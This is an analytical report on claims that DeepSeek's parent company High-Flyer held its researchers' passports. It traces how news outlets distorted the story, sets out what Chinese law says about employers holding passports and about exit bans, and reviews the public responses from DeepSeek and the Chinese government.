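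| Firstpost | 17 March 2025 | The government issued an order against visits to the United States | Officials warned people not to go, without a ban |

The Asia Business Daily is inconsistent about who confiscated the passports. It names the government in the first sentence of its article and High-Flyer two paragraphs later. Both could be true if officials had told High-Flyer to confiscate them, but the newspaper doesn't report that.

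If ForkLog were right that High-Flyer was "compelled", the restrictions could not be the company's own policy. The site quoted the phrase about trade and state secrets, so its writer may have seen the full article and found some mention of pressure there. But The Decoder also knew about the passports and still wrote that nobody had confirmed who was behind the restrictions. More likely, ForkLog's writer or a translator assumed that High-Flyer had no choice, since the site's headline already said the authorities had imposed the restrictions.

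The "national treasure" phrase was the reporters' own comparison, and the free part of their article does not attribute it to any official. NDTV and Firstpost reported it as a label from Xi's administration, while The Asia Business Daily wrote more cautiously that, according to "some reports," China's leadership used the term. The technology site Analytics Insight put the strongest version in its headline, *China Declares DeepSeek a National Treasure, Imposes Travel Ban on Engineers*, but Jain's article under it said that DeepSeek itself had withheld the passports. An official declaration would suggest that Beijing had an interest in where the engineers went, but a journalist's comparison is not evidence of such an interest.

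The claim passed from The Information to The Verge, then to Firstpost, and then to the Ukrainian site Novyny.LIVE. Firstpost reported in its headline that DeepSeek banned its employees from leaving, in its text that the company asked some of them to "refrain from going abroad", and further down that "China" is seizing passports. Novyny.LIVE's *DeepSeek developers now under travel restrictions from China* repeats the last version in a subheading, although the text underneath names High-Flyer.

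Another Ukrainian site, dev.ua, cited its sources more carefully, naming both The Verge and The Information. But it concluded that the engineers had "lost the right to leave the country", which describes an exit ban rather than an employer holding passports.

A few retellings still attributed the restrictions to the company. Readwhere's *Deepseek's Travel Ban*, a short item on a digital publishing platform, says that DeepSeek enforced the restrictions and that the government had not imposed a blanket ban. But it gives fear of foreign takeovers as one reason for collecting passports. That fear would explain screening investors, and the writer seems to have confused the two restrictions.

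### May 2026: passports enter Bloomberg's story

Bloomberg Law carried Bloomberg's report on the approval requirement at 8:12 a.m. UTC on 26 May 2026. In the syndicated text in ThePrint, Bloomberg mentions passports in only one sentence, noting that state-owned enterprises are known to hold those of their senior executives and of Communist Party officials. Bloomberg cites the Financial Times on Manus and The Wall Street Journal on the advice against US travel, but not The Information's report on DeepSeek, which is a little surprising because DeepSeek is one of the two companies Bloomberg named. Its reporters may have been unable to confirm the older story, or they may not have thought of it.

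Some outlets stayed close to this text, including Reuters, whose short item Asian Media Group republished. The next morning, *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026), in Fortune's technology newsletter, described passport holds as an old practice for academics, public employees and executives of state firms. That list adds academics to Bloomberg's, which mentioned university researchers only as people under travel restrictions, but it doesn't include anyone at DeepSeek.

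The Next Web published its version by that evening, Beijing time. It credited Bloomberg and described researchers at private AI firms handing passports to their employers, as if Bloomberg had found this across the industry. Several smaller sites and aggregators also brought passports into the story or added other details that Bloomberg had not reported. They include KOCPC, Mentat, Everhem's *Inside the Chinese AI Lockdown Nobody is Talking About* and Particle News' *China Broadens Travel Controls for Top AI Staff at Private Firms*.

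| Outlet | What it says | What Bloomberg's text says |
|---|---|---|
| The Next Web | Top researchers at private firms are surrendering passports to their employers | Selected people at private firms need official approval to travel |
| KOCPC | People under the new rule often give their passports to their employers for safekeeping | State-owned enterprises hold passports |
| Everhem | The oversight once reserved for state executives, passport holding included, now applies at Alibaba and DeepSeek | The government has extended travel restrictions to private firms |
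| Particle News | The authorities use "passport retention", and Beijing has explained the policy's aims | The industry ministry did not respond to a request for comment |
| Mentat | The travel rule reportedly also covers Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance | Alibaba and DeepSeek are the only companies named as affected |

Everhem's mistake is understandable, because Bloomberg mentions state firms holding passports in the sentence before it says that extending "travel restrictions" to private firms is unusual. Someone reading quickly could think "travel restrictions" meant holding passports.

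Mentat seems to have relied on The Next Web rather than Bloomberg. Its remark about an exit control without "judicial review" and its list of extra companies both resemble parts of The Next Web's article. The Next Web had named Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance as firms that officials had told to refuse American investment unless it had prior clearance, but Mentat included them in the story about travel.

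Particle News also wrote that regulators had expanded the rules "on Tuesday". Bloomberg published its report that day, but its sources did not say when the requirement had started. AI Tool Briefing likewise has a section on what "changed on May 26, 2026". Nobody has reported a formal announcement, though these dates might lead readers to picture one.

The stated reason for holding the passports also changed. At first it sounded like a company worried about leaks, and later like the government enforcing secrecy law. In March 2025, The Verge Today quoted The Information's phrase about information that "could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets", which lists trade secrets first. Noqta says DeepSeek's staff surrendered their passports because they had access to possible state secrets, and doesn't mention trade secrets. AI Tool Briefing does the same and adds an "official line" that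 treats AI models like nuclear technology. KOCPC keeps commercial secrets but calls the explanation the "official rationale".

The claim about headhunters may have changed in a similar way. Noqta reports that the Zhejiang authorities screened investors and also told headhunters to stop recruiting from DeepSeek. Only the claim about investors can be traced to The Information's free text. The warning to headhunters could have come from someone else, and Noqta could have attributed it to the province when combining the two claims.

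### The wrong dates

The Next Web wrote in May 2026 that the controls began at DeepSeek "earlier this year" and that staff began surrendering passports in March, shortly after R1 came out. The correct date is March 2025. AI Productivity's *China Restricts Overseas Travel for AI Researchers at Alibaba and DeepSeek* makes the same mistake more explicitly, dating R1's release to January 2026. KOCPC gives the correct date but credits "Singaporean media" with the report, which makes it look like separate reporting.

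The other wrong date is December 2025. On the day Bloomberg's story came out, The Cryptonomist's *China AI travel restrictions require approval for some Alibaba, DeepSeek leaders* (2026) said that Bloomberg had reported similar restrictions on some DeepSeek executives that December. AI Tool Briefing also attributes the December date to Bloomberg, and Mentat gives it without naming a source.

There appears to be no such report, by Bloomberg or anyone else. Bloomberg's May 2026 text doesn't mention one. 黃's and Internetua's accounts of Bloomberg's September story don't mention December or passports at DeepSeek, and both date the restrictions there to 2026.

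The Cryptonomist also gets the order of events wrong, saying that the authorities had barred the two Manus founders from travelling before the supposed December report. But Meta didn't announce the purchase that led to the ban until December 2025, and according to Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), officials summoned the two men in March 2026.

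There are two possible explanations for the December date, though both are guesses. A writer may have mistakenly applied the month of Meta's announcement of the Manus sale to DeepSeek. Or someone looking for an older story involving DeepSeek, Bloomberg and The Information may have found an unrelated one that Bloomberg relayed from The Information on 10 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) shows that this story was about smuggled chips.

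AI Tool Briefing also cites greatandhra for the passport claim. The Readwhere item may be a copy of that article, but nothing in the text Readwhere displays points to December. The text presents the restrictions as a response to R1's success and mentions the official advice against visiting America, which fits March 2025 much better.

The December versions also changed who was affected. The Information reported that executives forbade some of their staff to travel. The Cryptonomist and AI Tool Briefing said instead that the executives could not travel or that High-Flyer held their passports. This change makes the restrictions look less like company policy than they should, because managers would seldom restrict themselves unless someone above them wanted it.

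Both wrong dates shorten the time between High-Flyer's holding of passports and the approval requirement. If High-Flyer had started in December 2025 or March 2026, its practice would look like a trial run for the rule Bloomberg reported in May, and state direction would be an obvious explanation. With the correct date, the two reports are about fourteen months apart. Mentat uses the December date but draws the opposite conclusion, noting that High-Flyer acted months before any formal government requirement. The longer gap makes that point somewhat stronger.

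### Many articles, one report

About a dozen outlets ran the passport claim in the spring of 2025, and more did in May 2026. As far as anyone can tell, they all depend on The Information's article, so if that article is wrong, their reports are too.

One report based on a new source would be stronger evidence than any number of articles repeating The Information's report. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader of The Information thinks the claim has an 80% chance of being true, which is odds of 4 to 1. If NDTV repeated the claim without checking it, it was just as likely to repeat a false report as a true one, so the odds should stay at 4 to 1, even after fifty more articles of this kind. Now suppose an outlet with its own contacts at DeepSeek asks around, and is three times as likely to publish if the claim is true than if it is false. Its article would raise the odds to 12 to 1, or about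 92%.

Some retellings make it hard to tell that they contain no new reporting. NDTV credits The Information with the passport claim, then writes that Kylie Robison of The Verge "cited three unnamed sources" on the purpose of the travel ban. Robison's item said that The Information's report cited those sources, but a reader of NDTV's version would reasonably conclude that The Verge had found three of its own. Firstpost quoted Robison's sentences but mistakenly attributed them to The Information.

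The Next Web gives no source for its claim about other firms, which would otherwise be the most valuable addition. If Alibaba and others had begun collecting passports at about the same time as High-Flyer, it would be hard to believe that each company had thought of it independently, and official instructions or hints would be much more likely. Bloomberg's article does not report this. DeepSeek remains the only private AI company whose staff have handed over their passports according to people familiar with the company.

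## What Chinese law and ordinary practice say about employers holding passports

Private companies in China have no general right to keep employees' passports, and they had none in March 2025, when The Information published its story. Public bodies routinely collect their employees' passports, but under rules that cover officials and other public staff, not hedge fund employees. The state also does not need an employer's help to keep someone in the country. High-Flyer's reported practice is therefore hard to justify legally, whether its managers came up with it or officials asked for it.

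### What an employer may do

The Labour Contract Law has covered private employers since 2008. Article 9 forbids employers to keep the identity cards "and other documents" of workers they hire. The Chinese text is in *Labor Contract Law of the People's Republic of China* (2007), from the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), a US government body that monitors human rights and the rule of law in China. Article 9 does not name passports, but under Article 2 of the Passport Law, no organisation or individual may "illegally hold or detain any passport", as translated in CECC's *Passport Law of the People's Republic of China* (2006).

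Article 84, which sets the penalty for retaining documents, does not mention hiring, and the ban in the Passport Law applies at any time. High-Flyer's lawyers would therefore have a weak argument if they replied that Article 9 is about hiring, whereas the company apparently restricted travel by people who already worked there. The word "illegally" could allow someone with legal authority to hold a passport, but the company would have to show where its authority came from.

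The penalty is mild. Under Article 84, the labour authority orders the employer to return the document by a deadline and punishes it under "relevant" laws, but the article sets no amount. Its fine of 500 to 2,000 yuan per worker applies to employers who take money or property from their staff. The Passport Law sets no fine for withholding passports either, only for obtaining one by fraud, supplying forged or altered ones, or selling them. Even if an inspector applied the 2,000-yuan rate to fifty passports, High-Flyer would owe 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000.

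A researcher who wants her passport back can complain to the labour authority, whose inspectors may examine the company's records, or take the dispute to arbitration. Articles 38 and 46 also let her resign and claim severance pay if the company's rules break the law and harm her interests. The severance would be small compensation for a legal dispute with one of China's most admired AI companies. Someone who joined DeepSeek when it started in July 2023 and left in March 2025 would get two months' pay, with the monthly rate capped by Article 47 at three times the local average wage.

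An employee whose company holds her passport could be fined 2,000 to 5,000 yuan if she got a new one by telling the police that she had lost it, because Article 17 of the Passport Law penalizes obtaining a passport by deceit. Article 11 allows replacements for other good reasons, so she might tell the police the truth and ask for a new one, but it is unclear whether they would accept the company's holding her passport as a good reason.

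Article 23 of the Labour Contract Law lets employers protect trade secrets by agreeing confidentiality terms with staff and paying senior technical employees not to join a competitor after they leave. Article 24 limits these non-compete agreements to two years. But a Chinese company would struggle to enforce one against a researcher who had moved to California, so managers who feared American job offers might still have wanted to hold passports.

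### Which authorities may take a passport or stop a trip

Article 15 of the Passport Law lists the authorities that may seize a passport: the courts, prosecutors, the police, the state security organs and the administrative supervision organs. They may do so only when they need the passport for a case they are handling that involves the holder. If the holder refuses to hand it over, they can ask the issuing office to declare it invalid.

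The list does not include provincial governments or the industry ministry. The article also doesn't let any listed authority delegate the power to an employer. If an official in Zhejiang had asked High-Flyer to collect its researchers' passports as a precaution, the company would have had no clear legal basis to do so.

The authorities can stop a citizen from leaving China without taking her passport. Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, which CECC's *Exit and Entry Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012) reproduces in Chinese, gives six grounds for refusing to let a citizen leave. The first is that she has no valid travel document, so border officers will turn back an employee whose employer holds her passport, even though no authority has restricted her. The fifth is that she may endanger national security and interests and a department of the State Council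 has decided she must not leave.

The national-security ground is broad, because the department only has to conclude that harm is possible. But only central government departments can make that decision. An official in Hangzhou who wanted to stop a DeepSeek researcher from leaving China in March 2025 would have had to persuade a ministry in Beijing to use this clause. Calling the company would have been much easier. This makes informal guidance a little more plausible, but it is not evidence that anyone made such a call.

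Under Article 65, the department that imposes an exit ban must promptly notify the border inspectors, and must withdraw the ban when the reason for it ends. The 2012 law does not require anyone to tell the Chinese citizen concerned. In March 2025, a DeepSeek researcher could therefore have been under an exit ban without having been told.

Exit bans are common in China, mostly for reasons unrelated to technology. Safeguard Defenders, a human-rights group based in Spain, found about 136,000 court verdicts imposing them in 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a repost of a Globe and Mail article. The group said this was a tenfold increase over five years. A court or ministry can use an exit ban to keep someone in China without having her employer hold her passport.

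The law also treats a trip from the mainland to Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan as leaving the country, but travellers use separate permits for these trips. The accounts of DeepSeek mention only passports. If High-Flyer took only passports, a researcher with a valid permit could still have gone to Hong Kong, though she could not have flown on to Vancouver. The public bodies that Nye and Sun studied collect both passports and permits. Either High-Flyer let employees keep their permits, or the reporters used "passports" to mean all travel documents.

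### People with access to state secrets

Article 45 of China's revised State Secrets Law, in force since 1 May 2024, requires people who work with classified information to get approval from "relevant departments" before leaving the country. The authorities must refuse if they think the trip would endanger national security or cause serious losses to national interests.

The requirement is much older than DeepSeek. Articles 45 and 46 correspond to Articles 37 and 38 of the previous version, according to *中華人民共和国保守国家秘密法の改正について* (2024) by CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls. The side-by-side texts in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) show that the previous version took effect in October 2010. The authorities would not have needed a new rule to restrict a DeepSeek researcher's travel in early 2025 if her job gave her access to state secrets.

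Article 43 grades people in such jobs as core, important or ordinary. Their employer must vet them before giving them the job, and they must complete secrecy training and sign a pledge. If secrecy restrictions affect their lawful rights, they are entitled to compensation or other benefits under state rules. Even after resigning, a researcher in such a job would face a cooling-off period under Article 46, during which they could not travel abroad or take a new job in breach of the rules.

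Article 13 includes secrets in science and technology, so AI research can in principle be a state secret. But a private company cannot classify its own training methods just by calling them secret, because Article 17 gives that power to central and provincial bodies, those of larger cities, and organisations that they authorise. It would be odd to classify information that DeepSeek has already published, such as the weights of R1 (the numbers that make up the trained model), but its unpublished methods might qualify.

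A private company could also come under the system if it does classified work for the government. Article 42 requires a public body that commissions such work to sign a secrecy agreement with the company. Under Article 41, companies need a special licence for some of this work, such as weapons research. None of the passport reports says that DeepSeek had signed such an agreement or held such a licence.

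If DeepSeek did have classified work, Liang would have had a strong personal reason to control travel. The law's implementing rules (State Council, 2024) make the head of an organisation that handles state secrets responsible for secrecy there. They took effect on 1 September 2024, according to Xinhua's *China unveils rules for implementing Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). A cautious manager in that position might collect passports without being told to, which would fit the company's reported worry about information that "could constitute" state secrets.

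Article 45 requires approval for a trip but does not mention passports. The statute does not expressly entitle an employer to keep an employee's passport, even if she has classified access.

### Passport collection in the public sector

Chinese public employees are subject to different rules. Article 6 of the Passport Law requires state functionaries who apply for an ordinary passport to submit extra documents. In the public bodies that Nye and Sun studied, the personnel department keeps the passport between approved trips.

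In October 2024 the Financial Times reported that local authorities, which had earlier concentrated on officials, were collecting passports from ordinary teachers and other public employees. The report drew on interviews with more than a dozen public-sector workers and notices from education bureaus in half a dozen cities. The newspaper traced the practice to a 2003 national regulation on overseas travel that let local authorities keep the passports of mid-level and senior officials.

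One of the notices came from Ouhai, a district of Wenzhou in DeepSeek's home province. Teachers there who wanted to go abroad had to apply to their school, and could generally make one trip a year of less than 20 days. Those who refused to hand in their passports or travelled without permission could lose them for two to five years. Nobody appears to have published a national total of teachers who have lost control of their passports in this way.

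Bloomberg described state-owned enterprises as holding the passports of senior executives, and there is a legal reason to treat executives differently from other employees. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain that managers of state-owned enterprises count as public officials under the Supervision Law, along with civil servants and others who perform public duties. But a junior engineer at a state-owned carmaker is not obviously a public official, and the Labour Contract Law applies to state-owned companies as well as private ones. If the carmaker keeps her passport, the company's legal position may be little better than High-Flyer's.

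Public universities and research institutes have more freedom to hold their staff's passports. Under Article 96 of the Labour Contract Law, special national rules on the staff of public institutions override the law's general provisions. Private AI companies have no such exception.

According to Song and Guan, an official who fails to get her organisation's approval or to hand back her passport after a trip generally faces internal discipline. Even if she gets approval, a different authority can still impose an exit ban on her.

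Passport collection is familiar in China's public sector, so its use at DeepSeek is weaker evidence of state involvement than it would be in a country where no employer did this. A personnel manager who had worked at a state university could have copied the system without any official suggesting it. Researchers who had studied at Chinese universities might also have found the request unsurprising and complied without much argument. But an official who wanted to restrict travel by DeepSeek's employees would probably have thought of the same method, because it is so familiar.

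### One researcher's passport in three situations

If High-Flyer's personnel office had a DeepSeek researcher's passport in March 2025 and she wanted it back for the conference in Vancouver, her legal position would depend on how the office got it and whether she worked with state secrets.

| | The company demanded it | She deposited it by consent | She has access to state secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
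| Is this lawful? | Almost certainly not | Probably, as long as she can have it back when she asks | The state may restrict her travel, but the company needs a further rule to keep the passport |
| Who may refuse the trip? | Nobody, unless an authority has banned her from leaving | Nobody, unless an authority has banned her from leaving | The department that approves her travel |
| What record would there be? | Perhaps only an email or a line in a register | A signed form and a log of returns | A vetting file, a signed pledge and travel applications |
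| What happens when she resigns? | The company must return the passport | The company must return the passport | The company may return it, but limits on travel continue for a period |

A company most clearly breaches Article 9 of the Labour Contract Law and Article 2 of the Passport Law when it demands an employee's passport and she hands it over to keep her job. She has a right to get the passport back, and once she has it, border officers have no reason to stop her.

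A company that followed the proper procedure would create many written records. Article 4 requires an employer to discuss with staff any rule that directly affects their interests, negotiate it with the union or staff representatives, and then announce it. But managers who know that a rule is unlawful have good reason to give the order in person rather than in writing. If the researcher complained, the labour authority would have a file on the complaint and might have issued an order to return the passport. If she did not complain, the only record might be an entry in a register at High-Flyer.

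A personnel office may offer to look after employees' passports, perhaps because it arranges their flights and visas, and an employee may accept. If her consent is real, Article 9 of the Labour Contract Law probably doesn't ban the arrangement, because the verb it uses, *kouya*, usually means to hold something against the owner's will. The law has no provision on voluntary deposits, and no court ruling or official interpretation appears to settle the question.

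The arrangement stops being a deposit when an employee asks for her passport and the company refuses. A clause in her contract might not help the company, because Article 26 voids terms that an employer obtained by coercion or used to exclude a worker's rights. But it would be hard to prove that she signed unwillingly, since employees often agree to things they would rather refuse.

A signed form would show that an employee agreed, and a log would show how the arrangement worked. If the log showed that the company returned every passport within a day of a request, the arrangement would look like an ordinary office service. A note that a manager was waiting for a reply from a government bureau would be some of the best available evidence of official involvement. The public accounts do not show whether the DeepSeek researchers consented. The Verge reported in its headline that engineers handed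 in their passports, but in its text that the company took them.

**She has access to state secrets.** An authorised body has classified part of her work, DeepSeek has vetted her, and she has signed the pledge. She needs official approval to go to Vancouver even if she holds her own passport. If the authorities refuse, she cannot go. The refusal is lawful under Article 45 provided they think the trip would do the harm the article describes.

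Her file would contain the most evidence of the three. It would record her grade, the vetting, the training and each application to travel, and at least one government office would have copies of some of it. Outsiders might never see any of this, because the file could be confidential. But the researcher would know, because she would have signed the pledge. A source with classified access would have taken a serious risk by talking to The Information, which may be one reason its article mentions no such file.

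The approval requirement alone would not authorise High-Flyer to hold her passport. The company might be following a rule for classified staff that isn't in the statute, or it might have copied what public bodies do.

### Rules that came after March 2025

Several of the rules that now appear in articles about Chinese travel controls did not exist when High-Flyer reportedly collected the passports. Some came only a few weeks after The Information published its article on 14 March 2025. For example, the secrecy authorities published new rules on classifying state secrets on 18 March, and these took effect in May.

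| Rule | In force since | Did it apply in mid-March 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Passport Law | 1 January 2007 | Yes |
| Labour Contract Law | 1 January 2008 | Yes |
| Exit and Entry Administration Law | 1 July 2013 | Yes |
| Revised State Secrets Law | 1 May 2024 | Yes |
| Implementing rules for the State Secrets Law | 1 September 2024 | Yes |
| Rules on classifying state secrets | 1 May 2025 | No |
| Outbound investment rules (Order 837) | 1 July 2026 | No |
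| Exit and entry regulation (Order 841) | 15 September 2026 | No |

The State Council promulgated its exit and entry regulation on 22 July 2026, according to Mok's *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit* (2026). Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other central departments may ban a citizen from leaving China for violating export-control or technology-trade rules "in ways that may endanger national industrial security or technological security", as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). The article sets no maximum length for such a ban.

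Lawyers disagree about how much this changed. In a 2026 note on the regulation, CISTEC reads Article 4 as a clear legal basis for exit bans whenever national security may be at risk, even if the person has broken no specific rule, such as an export control. It mentions the Manus ban as an earlier case. Song and Guan read the technology ground more narrowly. They say the person must have broken a relevant rule and the breach must also threaten industrial or technological security. They add that the authorities may not bar someone from leaving merely because of her job or employer, and that the regulation creates no new general system of exit approval.

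The wording of Article 4 supports Song and Guan on the technology ground, since it begins with a citizen who violates the rules. But their narrow reading may protect a DeepSeek researcher less than it seems to, because the authorities can still use the older national-security ground in the 2012 law, which doesn't require a violation. The regulation also doesn't explain the approval requirement that Bloomberg reported in May 2026, which came before the regulation and applied to people because of their importance to the country. Article 45 of the State Secrets Law could be the legal basis for that requirement if the people on the list had classified access, but Bloomberg did not give one.

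Article 4 also gives provincial governments a power they lacked under the national-security ground in the 2012 law. If a citizen engages in illegal activities abroad that endanger national security, and a Chinese embassy or similar body verifies the facts, the government of her home province can now bar her from leaving again for six months to three years after her return. If officials in Zhejiang believed that a DeepSeek researcher had given away secrets in Vancouver, they would no longer need a ministry in Beijing to impose the ban, though they still could not use this power to stop her first trip.

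Under another provision, Article 2, immigration officers are to dissuade people, when necessary, from visiting the most dangerous countries. It concerns risks such as war, crime and disease, so it would be a poor basis for telling an AI researcher to avoid California.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, said the measures were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activities and would not affect ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026). But Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP, in the report carried by The New Indian Express, that the authorities can define security offences vaguely and adjust them easily, and that outsiders will learn how far the power reaches only from actual cases.

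The outbound investment rules are less relevant to a single traveller. Premier Li Qiang signed them on 5 May 2026, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Justice, NDRC, and MOFCOM Officials Answer Reporters' Questions* (2026), and the State Council published them on 1 June. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), also at Han Kun, describe them as the first systematic national regulations for Chinese investors operating outside the mainland. Another Han Kun analysis, 《国务院关于对外投资的规定》重点条款的深度解读 (2026), highlights that the rules control what crosses the border as part of an investment and extend to individual investors.

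The Australian Institute of International Affairs noted that the investment rules restrict sending technical staff abroad. The rules would probably apply if DeepSeek opened a laboratory in Singapore and moved twenty researchers there. They would be an odd reason to keep a researcher's passport, however, because travelling for a conference talk or a family holiday is not an investment.

The 2026 rules give companies a stronger motive to watch their employees' travel. Song and Guan advise technology firms to include foreign trips in their export-control procedures, with checks before departure and written records, and they single out AI researchers for particular attention. They do not suggest collecting passports. A company that began holding passports in late 2026 could at least cite worries about the new regulation, but High-Flyer had no such reason in March 2025.

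### Whether the law points to the company or the state

Officials who wanted to formally restrict a researcher's travel in early 2025 had better ways to do it than having High-Flyer hold her passport. A central government department could have barred her from leaving at the border, or an authorised body could have classified her work and made her apply for each trip. Neither method requires the company to have her passport, so the reports that High-Flyer kept passports are slight evidence against a formal state order. The evidence is weak because public bodies often both require approval for travel and hold the passport, and someone in government may have wanted DeepSeek to do the same.

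Chinese law forbids what The Information describes, but the authorities barely punish employers for holding passports and an ambitious researcher has little to gain from complaining, so the ban is not a good reason to doubt the report. The ban also gives everyone involved a reason to put as little as possible in writing, whether the idea came from Liang or from an official. Because the statutes only establish what High-Flyer was allowed to do, it would take a company register, a labour complaint or a researcher's secrecy pledge from before March 2025 to show what it did and on whose authority.

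## What DeepSeek and the Chinese government have said and done in public

Neither DeepSeek nor High-Flyer appears to have publicly confirmed or denied holding employees' passports, and no Chinese ministry is known to have commented on the claim. Reporters who asked about the wider travel controls also learned almost nothing. DeepSeek's actions are a little more informative, mainly because the company has openly tried to stop other firms from hiring away its staff.

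### Requests for comment

| Date | Subject | Who received the question | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | Official advice against visiting the United States | State Council Information Office | No immediate reply |
| March 2025 | The passports | DeepSeek | No known answer |
| 26 March 2026 | The exit ban on Manus's founders | Foreign ministry | The spokesperson was "unaware" of it |
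| 26 May 2026 | The approval requirement | DeepSeek, Alibaba and the industry ministry | No reply |

The first lack of response may mean only that the office was closed. Taipei Times (2025) carried the Reuters story that mentions it. Reuters was following up a Wall Street Journal report published on a Friday in the United States, when it was already night or Saturday in Beijing.

In May 2026 Bloomberg faxed its question to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to the text in ThePrint, but that may have been the wrong ministry. Eight days later MLex, a news service that covers regulation, attributed the new measures to the Exit-Entry Administration under the Ministry of Public Security (*China tightens exit controls on top AI talent amid US tech rivalry*, 2026). MLex wrote that it "has learned" this, which usually means an anonymous source. If MLex is right, the police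 authorities responsible for passports and exit controls run the approval requirement. That would be evidence that the state directed the 2026 controls, but it wouldn't show who wanted the passports held a year earlier.

Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, also says that DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond to a request. It is unclear whether the magazine made the request itself or was repeating Bloomberg.

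China's foreign ministry takes questions from foreign reporters on most working days. Bloomberg's May story came out late in the afternoon in Beijing, so reporters probably couldn't have raised it until the next day's briefing. The transcript of that briefing, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on May 27, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), contains no question about AI staff. Neither does the transcript the ministry published on 28 May, nor its transcript of 3 March 2025, the Monday after the Journal's report. But the ministry has sometimes left awkward questions out of its transcripts, so a reporter may have asked and received no useful answer.

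A direct question would probably not have drawn much information. At the 27 May briefing, Reuters asked about a man who had reached South Korea in a rubber boat and who, according to The New York Times, had tried to leave China before. Mao replied, "I'm not familiar with that."

Chinese officials discuss exit controls when they have a general rule to announce. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) publicised the September exit and entry regulation on 31 July. Officials from the justice and public security ministries and the immigration administration then explained it to reporters. According to *841 号令深度解读*, a Chinese-language analysis by the Han Kun lawyers Song and Guan (宋 and 管, 2026), the officials presented it as closing gaps in three areas, none of which concerns a list of AI researchers: the safety of citizens going abroad, the entry of foreigners,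 and the supervision of visa and travel agents and similar intermediaries.

Officials are also willing to talk about DeepSeek when another government restricts it, as in *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek*, published by the state newspaper China Daily on 20 October 2026. Their silence on the passports is not evidence for either company policy or state direction. Officials would have little reason to admit that the state had asked for the passports, and if it hadn't, they could regard the matter as High-Flyer's business.

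### Cui Tianyi's reply about foreigners

DeepSeek staff sometimes respond to rumours. In June 2026 Cui Tianyi, who leads DeepSeek's Harness team, wrote on X that his new team was badly short of people. A harness is software that connects an AI model to files and other tools so it can carry out tasks. *DeepSeek’s Harness team rushes to join the global AI agent race* (Chang, 2026) dates the post to 20 June, while Chinese outlets give 21 June, perhaps because of time zones.

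IT之家's *DeepSeek崔添翼回应“不招外国人”质疑* (2026) reports Cui's reply to a comment that DeepSeek does not hire foreigners. Cui said the company has no rule against hiring them but needs people who can work in Chinese, just as similar American companies need people who can work in English.

Cui's reply is weak evidence that DeepSeek would also have denied the passport story if it were false. The company did have a reason to deny it, because by then the story had been circulating again for almost a month and could easily have put off the people Cui was trying to recruit. But he was replying to a comment under his own job advertisement, which is much easier than issuing a company statement about travel. He had also joined DeepSeek only in March 2026, a year after The Information's article, and may not have known what happened before he arrived.

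DeepSeek also usually does not respond to the press. For a profile in January 2025, Reuters could find only two media interviews with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, both with the Chinese outlet Waves, and DeepSeek did not respond when Reuters asked for another (Fidelity, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*). The following month, researchers found code on the login page of DeepSeek's chatbot that connected to systems owned by China Mobile, a state telecommunications company. DeepSeek did not answer emails about that either, according to Fortune (2025). Since DeepSeek has ignored a question about its users' data, it could well ignore one about its employees' passports, whether or not the report is true.

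DeepSeek would have had good reasons to stay quiet about the passports whether or not the report is true. If it is true, confirming it would mean admitting to something Chinese law almost certainly forbids, and a false denial could provoke an employee into contradicting it. If officials were involved, managers might not feel free to mention them. If the report is false, a denial would still bring the story back into the news. So the silence barely changes the odds that High-Flyer holds passports, and it doesn't help identify who made the decision.

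Cui's reply is slightly more useful as evidence of how DeepSeek treats its staff. He was discussing recruitment on a foreign platform, and a month earlier Chen Deli, a senior researcher, had revealed on X that the team was building a coding product. Evidently some senior staff can speak to a foreign audience despite the company's fear of leaks. That fits selective restrictions better than a general rule of secrecy, though either a manager or an official could have decided whom to restrict.

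### Liang and the Paris summit

Liang's reported refusal to attend the AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 is the best-known example of someone at DeepSeek not travelling. Shortly before the summit, Macau Daily Times reported that the organisers had invited him but that it was unclear whether he would come. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng Attends AI Summit in Paris* (2025) mentions only an invitation in its text, despite its headline. The Asia Business Daily later reported that he had declined, which is probably right, since TMTPost gives no detail of anything he did in Paris.

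He may have followed the official advice on travel, but Beijing was not boycotting the summit, and sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing.

Liang's other invitations that month suggest a simpler explanation. Trivium China (2025) thought DeepSeek had probably declined to join the Zhejiang party secretary's symposium, held two days after the summit. It noted that the company had kept a low profile apart from accepting some invitations from national leaders such as Xi Jinping and Premier Li Qiang. It also suggested that DeepSeek's main problem was a shortage of computing power, which provincial officials could do little about.

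Liang did go to Xi's meeting with business leaders a few days later. According to The Standard's *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi*, the state broadcaster CCTV and Xinhua named only some of the guests, and a social media account run by another part of the state media confirmed that he was there.

If Trivium guessed correctly, Liang turned down a foreign government and his own provincial leadership within about a week. Someone who avoids public events would do that without any advice about travel, so the refusal favours neither explanation. It is also poor evidence about the passports, because a chief executive who chooses to stay home is in a very different position from an engineer whose employer won't let her travel.

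### DeepSeek staff at conferences abroad

If a DeepSeek researcher appeared in person at a foreign conference after March 2025, that would show that the company had no total travel ban. But The Information reported restrictions on only some staff, so High-Flyer could still be holding other employees' passports.

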